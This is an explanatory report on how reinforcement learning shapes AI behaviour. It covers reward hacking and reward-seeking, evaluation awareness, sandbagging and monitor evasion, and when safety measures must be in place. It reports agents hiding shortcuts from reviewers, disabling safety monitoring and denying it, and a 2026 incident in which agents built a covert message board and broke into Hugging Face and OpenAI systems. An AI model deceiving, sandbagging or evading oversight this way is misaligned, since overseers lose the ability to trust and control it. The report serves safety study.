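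*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on verifiable tasks, but did not reproduce the result. Olmo may have had too little RL, or the wrong kind, to become a reward-seeker. This kind of training therefore doesn't always produce the tendency. Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment on o3 because only OpenAI has the saved versions of that model.

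### The mathematics of traits that spread

Training can make a behaviour more common even if the grader never checks for it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection, the Price equation:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and T is the average of s over all the attempts a model might make. The weight ω is the factor by which one training step changes the probability of an attempt. The second term is zero for any trait that depends only on the output, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The change in T then equals the covariance of ω and s, which is the average of ω × s minus the product of their separate averages.

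Suppose that 20% of an agent's attempts begin with a search for the test file (s = 1 for these attempts and 0 for the rest). These attempts pass more often, so a training step multiplies their probability by ω = 1.2 and the probability of the others by ω = 0.95. The average of ω is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1, which keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The average of ω × s is 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, so the covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. This is the increase in the share of attempts that search for the test file, from 20% to 24%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the search caused the success, so a trait that merely accompanies success also spreads.

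Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this with a model of half a billion weights. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They trained separate copies with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. After 100 updates, the copies whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched the change throughout.

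The grader in this experiment made no mistakes, so a better grader would not have prevented the problem. With four options, a hint that is correct half the time is twice as likely to be right as a random guess, so a model that struggles with arithmetic scores higher by following it. Giving wrong hints more often in training would have prevented this.

The equation describes changes in traits accurately, but on its own it doesn't predict which traits will spread, because researchers have to compare the model before and after a step to find ω. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to explain what drives the changes. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers checked it on several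 models and RL set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because every environment has a grader.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can pass each environment either with a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader wants. Both score equally well, but at first the model is 10,000 times as likely to use the trick. Each training step takes place in one environment and multiplies the weight of both strategies there by 1.01. The general strategy carries its gain over to every other environment, while the trick does not. After N steps spread evenly over M environments, the general strategy has gained on each trick by a factor of

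1.01^(N(1 − 1/M))

With N = 1,000, the result depends heavily on M:

| Number of environments | Gain of the general strategy over each trick | Final share of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.01% |
| 2 | 145 times | 1.4% |
| 10 | about 7,700 times | 44% |
| 100 | about 19,000 times | 65% |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. The calculation assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly between environments, but real transfer is often poor. It also assumes that the model tries the strategy often enough for training to reinforce it. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, examines the starting probability more carefully. Reward-seeking came to dominate even when it was very rare at the start, provided the training environments were varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability required multiplying the variety by roughly the same factor.

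This is awkward for developers, because varying the training is also the usual way to prevent agents from learning narrow tricks. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right. Moving the coin around would have corrected that, but it would not distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that wants the reward, because both would collect the coin wherever it was.

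The o3 results do not test the prediction about variety, because the saved versions differ in how much training they had. To test it directly, researchers could train copies of one model for the same number of steps on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 environments and then measure each copy's gap.

Variety can also spread good behaviour. OpenAI used RL on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits, and reports broad improvements on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in areas outside the training. The same mathematics applies here, because the covariance can favour honesty as easily as cheating. The result depends on which behaviour goes along with high scores across the environments a company uses.

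### From high scores to lasting goals

Arguments about loss of control depend on a system having long-term goals, which make gaining power and avoiding shutdown useful. Reward-seeking alone doesn't give a model such goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode (the attempt in progress). Such a model has little reason to care whether anyone switches it off afterwards. Qi and colleagues looked for self-preservation, sabotage of research and reward-seeking beyond the episode, and found no evidence of any, even though they had trained their model on the worst environments available.

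A motivation can also be much smaller than a goal. In a separate analysis of what RL selects for, Redwood Research defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions the model believes will lead to some result. Its example is the pattern that an opening bracket in a program should have a closing one. A model can have many such patterns without any overall plan.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the further step to lasting goals. One argument for expecting this step is based on counting the possible goals. Almost any ambitious long-term goal could lead a model to behave well in training in order to protect that goal, which is called deceptive alignment. There are far more such goals than goals developers would want, so training might be likely to produce one of them.

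Carlsmith replies that training can select against scheming goals even if they vastly outnumber harmless ones. If there were 2^100 scheming goals for every harmless one, 100 updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would be enough, and companies make many thousands of updates. This works only if the two kinds of model differ in ways that affect the updates. A schemer that behaves perfectly in training gets the same scores as a harmless model, so training can't select against it based on its behaviour. Other differences might still count against it, such as the effort of reasoning about a hidden plan. Carlsmith remained worried that training would produce such goals for one reason or another, but also felt that scheming was a rather specific story that requires several things to be true at once.

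A model might pursue reward for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal, and experiments can't easily tell which. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between the two. The two kinds of model would behave differently only if they believed that graders no longer had any power over them. A model that wanted reward for its own sake would then have nothing to aim at, while one that was protecting another goal could start to pursue that goal.

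A reward-seeker without lasting goals can still do serious harm, as the simulated attacks show. Qi and colleagues' model gained unauthorised access because the access helped it score well. This resembles power-seeking, but the motive ends with the task. That limit is less reassuring for longer tasks. An agent gains little from extra computing power or from avoiding interruption on a five-minute task, but both would be useful on a task that runs for months. A goal that lasts only for the episode could then lead to much the same behaviour as a long-term one. Training tasks are getting longer, so this may matter sooner than any change in the kind of goals models have.

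Reward hacking is well established on present evidence, and reward-seeking has appeared in some models but not others. The evidence does not show that this training leads models to seek power for its own sake.

### Do newer models cheat less?

Reducing reward hacking might also weaken the tendencies that grow out of it, but the evidence that companies are reducing it is mixed. In January 2026 Barber and Denain wrote that, in their own assessment, models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the previous year, though it remained a top concern in the accompanying interviews. Five months later, METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than it had in any previous public model.

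The newest results are better for some companies. Gray Swan, an AI security firm, has published a benchmark of 25 scenarios in which an agent has a chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report these rates:

| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
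| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models with a great deal of RL, and those models cheated least, which is strong evidence that heavy use of RL doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. But even a low rate matters for an agent that works all day, because it may have many chances to cheat. Over 100 independent opportunities, a rate of 0.8% gives a 55% chance of at least one cheat, and a rate of 4.1% gives a 98% chance. A low rate also doesn't show what motivates the model, because a reward-seeker that has learned that graders now punish cheating would score well on this benchmark too.

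Goodfire's technique tries to deal with that by rewarding the way a model reaches an answer. The company trains a small program, a probe, to recognise a concept such as cheating in the model's internal activity, and uses the probe's output as part of the score. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating. It has tested the technique only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones, and a larger model might learn to cheat in ways the probe doesn't recognise.

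### The cases OpenAI has published

OpenAI's agents provide evidence from outside planned experiments. In the incident that began in late June 2026, about 1,200 agents in its cybersecurity evaluations exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it*. They worked out how the system produced the answers to their tasks, then spent days on a way to hide this because they were concerned that a human reviewer would disqualify them. The concealment was meant to protect their scores, which fits reward-seeking better than a wish for power. Booth draws the same conclusion about the year's incidents in general.

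By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more recent cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps removing obstacles to its task, but also said it had no satisfying explanation.

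Training that scores only the outcome could plausibly produce over-persistence. An agent that gives up at an obstacle gets nothing, while one that finds a way round may get full marks, so RL reinforces persistence whether or not the obstacle was there for a reason. This could happen even if the agent doesn't care about graders or power. It accounts less well for the false denial, which did not remove an obstacle to the task. The agent may have expected someone to judge its report as well as its work, or it may have been wrong about what it had done.

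The two explanations call for different remedies. If the agents are merely over-persistent, clear rules about what they may change should help a good deal, as should training tasks in which stopping earns the best score. If they are reward-seeking, the same training might teach them only that graders dislike this particular kind of interference. Researchers could test which explanation is right by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to these agents and checking whether their respect for monitoring depends on what they believe the grader rewards.

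The published cases can't establish how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which ones to disclose and a count means little without the number of tasks its agents performed. The cases are concentrated in May and June, perhaps because training has improved since then, or just because incidents take time to find and investigate.

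## Awareness of being tested, and what a failed test shows

Most evidence about dangerous skills and tendencies comes from tests, and a test predicts real behaviour only if the model acts much the same way in the test as in real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or hide a skill that would lead its developer to restrict it. A model that isn't hiding anything can also fail a test of a skill it has, perhaps because the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

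### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Laine and colleagues published an early measure, the Situational Awareness Dataset, in 2024. Its questions test what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. In some tasks, the model has to tell whether an input comes from testing or from deployment to real users.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models scored well above chance. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

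OpenAI has since used the same method on a newer model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 read transcripts of its own work, some from standard tests and some from real ChatGPT conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of tests correctly, and mistook only 5.38% of the real conversations for tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the conversations it mislabelled, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

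If a model behaved well only when it thought it was being tested, then at these rates testers would see good behaviour almost every time, while users would see its other behaviour in about 95% of real conversations.

But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs of awareness:

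| Measure | Standard tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the transcript as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Says while working that it is in an alignment test (one that checks for unwanted behaviour) | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

### What newer models show

Measures of test awareness can move in opposite directions. When AISI asked the models after each interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. Yet Donnelly and colleagues report that the share of interactions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who looked only at these unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

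OpenAI's models have become more likely to say they are being tested. In Apollo Research's tests, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo said this was not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because of the awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing. In another case, mentioned in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment at all because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

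Heidari and colleagues also looked for awareness in the internal activity of six open models, building a probe for each to separate test prompts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every probe scored above 0.7 at its best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no verbal sign of awareness, and the probe's reading barely predicted which responses did show one.

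Donnelly and colleagues tested methods for detecting test awareness from a model's internal activity. To have a known answer to check against, they trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a section sign (§) to its response whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict when the sign would appear. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. Models' reasoning is also becoming less visible to evaluators in general.

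### Does practice in simulations teach models to recognise them?

Training environments share many features with tests, such as invented companies and tasks with one clear output. A model that has practised in thousands of these environments might learn to recognise such features as signs of a test. It can also score higher by working out what the grader rewards.

However, RL in simulations does not directly reward a model for telling simulations apart from reality, because every training task is a simulation. A model could learn to assume there is always a grader, which would make it worse at noticing when a real person is depending on it.

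The best evidence that RL matters comes from the o3 training run in which reward-seeking also grew. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with Apollo, reports that the model's stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests during this run, although the run included no alignment environments. It stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model wasn't simply calling everything a test. In a test where the model could falsify a log, it reasoned about oversight increasingly often while its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the change. But the model used terms such as "evaluation" and "training environment" almost interchangeably, so it is often unclear which it believed it was in.

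Anthropic has seen a similar rise. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the Opus 4.5 system card says that the model's stated awareness of being tested increased during training.

Outsiders can study the question in Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from every stage of training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave these versions 444 prompts from safety tests. After pre-training, only about 1.2% of the model's readable chains of reasoning mentioned a test. Fine-tuning on worked examples raised the rate, largely because the examples mentioned tests. In a sample of safety prompts, 21% of the example responses did so. Training on preferred answers then lowered the rate, and RL on verifiable tasks raised it again by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

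That last rise may mean that RL made Olmo 3 more likely to mention tests without making it better at recognising them. Using probes, Heidari and colleagues found that the model's internal distinction between test and real prompts was already present after pre-training. It became sharper with fine-tuning on examples and then stayed stable, including through RL. Bharadwaj and Kirk doubt that their own results carry over to frontier models, which companies train quite differently.

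Awareness of being tested also has causes other than RL. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this awareness rises with model size in several families of open models.

By the standard of the three verdicts, reasoning about tests and graders has transferred from RL to situations that the training did not cover. These studies do not show that practice in simulated workplaces teaches a model to recognise simulations, because none of them compares such practice with other kinds of RL. A direct experiment would train one copy of a model in simulated offices and another on plain questions for the same length of time, then test how well each distinguishes records of an unfamiliar simulated office from records of a real one.

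### How much awareness changes the results

Stated awareness of being tested seems to have a modest effect on average scores. Bharadwaj and Kirk cite a study by Goodfire and AISI in which open models mentioned being tested in about 3% to 6% of responses, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. At the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (6% of 18 points). Unstated awareness could add to this effect.

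The effect can be larger in some settings. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of those in which it didn't. The two groups may differ in other ways, since an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and caution. In one episode, a model noted that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer. It then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and did so.

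Stated awareness of being tested doesn't explain why Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran both models on 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and Astra had 53% fewer serious violations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer.

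Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more clearly. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, sometimes for correct reasons. If Astra attacks only when it correctly identifies the setting as simulated, the test overstates the danger. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

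### When a failure shows inability

A failed test is strong evidence that a model lacks a skill if the testers worked hard enough to elicit it, the model tried, and the test was close to the real task.

OpenAI's biology tests show how weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about hard-to-find practical knowledge (63.33%), well below the expert baseline of 80%. But safety training had taught it to refuse some of these questions, and when OpenAI counted its 16 refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. Astra's true ability lies somewhere between the two scores, so the raw score can't show that it is below the baseline. OpenAI describes its capability tests in general as a lower bound, because better prompts, fine-tuning, longer attempts or different software might bring out more ability.

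Small differences between a test and real use can matter a lot. Williams and colleagues try to avoid them by taking real conversations with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed similar awareness of being tested in these simulated conversations and in real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on every measure. Yet the method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the error came from differences between the test set-up and the live service.

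Agents are harder to test this way because the tool responses must be realistic too. With a basic tool simulator, a judge model comparing a real and a simulated continuation picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator access to the original code, past tool responses and a read-only network connection raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

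Some tests can't be disguised, however realistic the tools are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) runs ordinary work tasks through AISI's testing software to separate two kinds of clue that a model is being tested: those in the environment and those in the task. Better software can remove clues in the environment, but if companies don't yet use models for a certain high-stakes job, a request to do that job is still a clue.

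### Bringing out a skill that a model hides

Testers rarely know what a model could have done, so they have difficulty checking whether it tried. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding skills on purpose. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, and compared the results with the models' performance when given it.

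Fine-tuning on good examples recovered most of the hidden performance. Tasks with long answers, such as writing code, often needed only a single example, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on examples from one subject could also recover hidden performance in others, even when the researchers had locked each subject with its own password. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the performance.

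RL was less reliable. Given only a score of right or wrong, it recovered most of the hidden coding skill. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, so there were few correct solutions to reinforce. Impossible tasks are useless in ordinary training for the same reason.

These results make fine-tuning a useful check when testers have good examples. They are less reassuring for skills beyond those of human experts, since nobody can write the examples. A model that holds back deliberately might also never produce a correct attempt for RL to reinforce. The locks in the experiment were simple and not designed to resist fine-tuning. Very small models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock.

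### Deliberate underperformance by recent models

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. In September 2026, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then also told it to avoid detection. A monitor checking its reasoning for sandbagging caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

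OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the shorter public statement released with the model, likewise says that Astra can underperform strategically without being detected. It stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. They show that Astra can do this, not that it is inclined to. The monitors also read only what the model produced, so fine-tuning it on good examples might still reveal the hidden knowledge.

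There is some evidence that models sandbag without being told to. In one scenario from OpenAI and Apollo's study of o3, the model learns that scoring above a certain level will stop its deployment, but nobody tells it to score low or gives it a goal. The late version from the capabilities run underperformed in 1.7% of attempts, and the released model did so in 10.8%. The scenario gives the model an unusually clear motive, so these rates don't show how often models sandbag on ordinary tests, but they do mean testers can't assume it never happens.

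### What a failed test does to the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should change an estimate:

P(skill | failure) = s·f / (s·f + (1 − s)·u)

Here s is the probability, before the test, that the model has the skill, f is the probability that a model with the skill fails the test, and u is the probability that a model without the skill fails it.

Suppose that 30% of models have the skill (s) and 98% of those without it fail the test (u). Of 1,000 models, 300 have the skill and 700 don't. If 30% of the capable models fail (f), that makes 90 failures, along with 686 among the others. The chance that a failed model has the skill is 90 out of 776, or about 12%. If f is only 5%, the chance is 15 out of 701, or about 2%.

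| Chance that a capable model fails (f) | Chance that a failed model has the skill |
|---|---|
| 90% | 28% |
| 30% | 12% |
| 5% | 2% |

If f is 90%, the test is hardly worth running. Better elicitation, more effort from the model and a more realistic task all lower f. The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If related tests had already made the skill 70% likely, a failure with f at 30% would still leave it about 42% likely.

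Repeating the test helps only if the failures have separate causes. Two independent failures with f at 30% would reduce the 12% to about 4%. But if a capable model fails because it lacks a necessary tool, it will fail the second time too. Similarly, if 5% of capable models would sandbag (deliberately fail) every time, no number of repeats could bring the estimate below about 2%. Testers would have to change the method, for instance by fine-tuning the model on good examples.

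### When a pass overstates ability

The opposite error occurs when a model passes a test but can't do the real task. In the example with f at 30%, 210 capable models and 14 others pass, so a model that passes has about a 94% chance of having the skill. If the simulation is so much tidier than the real task that 20% of the models without the skill can pass it, then 140 of them pass, and the chance falls to 60% (210 out of 350).

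Both the sim-to-real gap and cheating can produce false passes, and cheating did so in METR's time-horizon tests. Agents also succeed less often on research tasks inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest.

Familiar material is another cause. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on a technology company's blog, reports that the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new problems may have been harder, but Astra may also have recognised the old faults from its training data. Knowledge of old faults is useful to a criminal attacking systems that nobody has updated. It is much weaker evidence that the model could break into a well-maintained system, where the attacker has to find a fault that nobody has described.

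## When safety measures have to be in place

Even an accurate test is of little use if the result arrives after the model has had a chance to do harm. Developers can require a safety measure to be ready at any of four moments:

- **Before training.** The developer decides whether to build the model at all, and secures the computers it will train on.
- **During training.** An agent can run commands from its first practice task, so the sandboxes have to hold, and someone with the authority to stop the run has to be watching.
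- **Before internal use.** Staff begin to give the model access to the company's own code, data and computing clusters.
- **Before release.** Customers get access, and some of them will try to misuse it. If the company publishes the weights, this is also its last chance to act, because it can't recall the copies.

Release is the easiest deadline for outsiders to check because it is public. But the most serious incident of 2026 began in a model that OpenAI never planned to release, about two months before anyone outside the company knew of the incident.

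### How the July 2026 incident began in training

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model it calls Internal Model 1. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent asked other agents for a missing file by leaving a note in a package manager, an internal service that agents used to install software. Two weeks later, an agent tricked this service, which had its own internet connection, into sending requests to outside addresses. Agents shared such methods through their notes.

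By 4 July the agents' traffic had crashed the service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the notes. The people leading the response did not understand that agents had been using the service as a message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and regained internet access.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them. They then turned to OpenAI's own network and had administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the agents. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, 69 days after the first note and nine days after agents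 first ran commands at Hugging Face.

A rule that required safeguards only before release would never have applied to Internal Model 1. OpenAI already had many of the right safeguards, but it had built them for customers. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions made the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI also used monitors to read agents' written reasoning during many training runs, but not during these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

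Waiting until the end of training to start monitoring would also have been too late, because agents had already formed two habits by then. In a run that contributed to Internal Model 1, they increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training then reinforced the behaviour. They also sent each other unauthorised messages more often. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of legitimate training in teamwork, which would make it a case of transfer.

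Some measures belong even earlier, in the design of the tasks. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training agents to report a broken or impossible task and stop, an option it has to build into an environment before training begins.

People had also seen warning signs. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not learn what this meant. METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that agents in use inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge.

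After the incident, METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. They published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's technical report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Such an investigation can improve later safeguards, but only after the harm has occurred.

OpenAI has since made its own deadlines earlier. It now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. When the monitor raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, activity stopped only after someone recognised the danger.

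A check before release can still prevent harm to customers. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The problems reportedly included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. But OpenAI had already been running the model on its own computers before it made that decision.

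### A rule for when to start

Since a measure takes time to build, knowing its deadline is not enough. Suppose that an agent's time horizon is now h hours and doubles every D months. After t months it will be h × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to a threshold of H hours and solving for t gives

months left = D × log2(H / h)

Work on a measure has to start once the number of months left falls to the number of months the measure takes to build.

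If the present horizon is 40 hours (one working week) and the threshold is 167 hours (about one month of full-time work), the horizon has to grow 4.2-fold, or 2.06 doublings, to reach the threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 7.4 months. A safety measure that takes a year to build, even if work starts now, would be ready almost five months after the threshold is reached.

Agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, by a factor of up to 33 in Naam's comparison. Exponential growth closes even a gap that large fairly quickly, so safety measures are still urgent. The table shows the months left for three levels of real ability and three rates of growth.

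| Present horizon on real work | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 hours (10 times lower) | 19 | 27 | 38 |
| 1.2 hours (33 times lower) | 26 | 36 | 50 |

A tenfold gap adds only 12 months at the current rate. Slower growth lengthens the whole wait proportionally, so it adds the most time when the gap is also large. The success rates of OpenAI's agents on researchers' tasks imply a doubling time of roughly five months, and METR originally estimated seven months.

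The answer also depends on how reliable an agent has to be before it is dangerous. The 80% horizon of OpenAI's internal agents is about 16 minutes, and at its measured growth rate it would take about 14 years to reach 167 hours. Two data points seven months apart can't support a forecast that long, but they show why a manager waiting for dependable agents and a security team worried about attackers can reach very different dates from the same data. The security team should use the 50% horizon or an even lower success rate, because failed attempts often do an attacker little harm.

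Growth could also speed up. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 26 months in the bottom row would shrink to 19, while the 7 months in the top row would hardly change. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, report strong disagreement about how much acceleration to expect. They also doubt that any particular time horizon marks the point where AI could replace a company's programmers. The 167-hour threshold is therefore only an example, and making it ten times higher or lower would move the date by a year at the current rate.

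Published figures can also lag behind the best models, because some models, like those METR saw at Anthropic, stay unreleased for months. If the strongest internal models are 3 months ahead of the public ones, the 7 months become about 4.

### Turning the rule into a trigger

The same equation shows how early a company should act if it waits for a test result. To have a measure ready at threshold H, it must start building when the horizon reaches

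trigger = H / 2^(B / D)

where B is the number of months the measure takes to build. For the 167-hour threshold, the triggers are:

| Time to build the measure | Trigger if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 94 hours | 124 hours |
| 6 months | 53 hours | 92 hours |
| 12 months | 17 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 16 hours |

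If growth is fast, a company that needs a year to secure its computers should start when agents reach a time horizon of 17 hours, a tenth of the 167 hours it is worried about. That is just above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers measurements on its older set of tasks unreliable. If the company waited for a clear measurement of 167 hours, it would start at least a year late.

### What the developers have promised

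Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that ties safety measures to what their models can do. All three include AI research among the abilities they track. The OpenAI entry below is from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind entry is from the September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer | Thresholds for AI research | Safety margin |
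|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or AI's help doubles the pace of progress | A doubling that Anthropic expects counts as well as one it has observed |
| OpenAI | "High": like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | "High" requires safeguards before deployment, and "Critical" requires them during development too |
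| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress compared with the past, or could fully automate any team of AI researchers at Google at comparable cost | Alert levels set below the threshold, so that a warning comes before the model reaches it |

Anthropic's threshold comes much earlier than OpenAI's highest one, "Critical". Anthropic's is met when the company's progress reaches twice its old pace, while OpenAI's requires five times the old pace. The comparison is rough because the companies use different starting points. OpenAI may already have passed its lower threshold, "High", since nearly all the researchers it polled preferred its newest internal model to a mid-career engineer.

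The companies also differ in which deadline they emphasise. Google DeepMind requires a formal review before it releases a model that has reached a threshold and, for its AI-research thresholds, also before large-scale internal use. OpenAI acted earlier still with GPT-6 Astra, confining work on the model to more secure research environments on 7 August, after preliminary evidence that it might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking. Acting before a firm result is sensible when the model could use a capability while it is still being confirmed.

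### Anthropic's line of two years in one

Anthropic's second threshold is the clearest test so far of whether a company can recognise that it has reached a threshold it set itself. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires progress in one year that would have taken two years at the earlier pace. It must be plausible that AI did a substantial part of the work, so a doubling that came only from more staff or computing power would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

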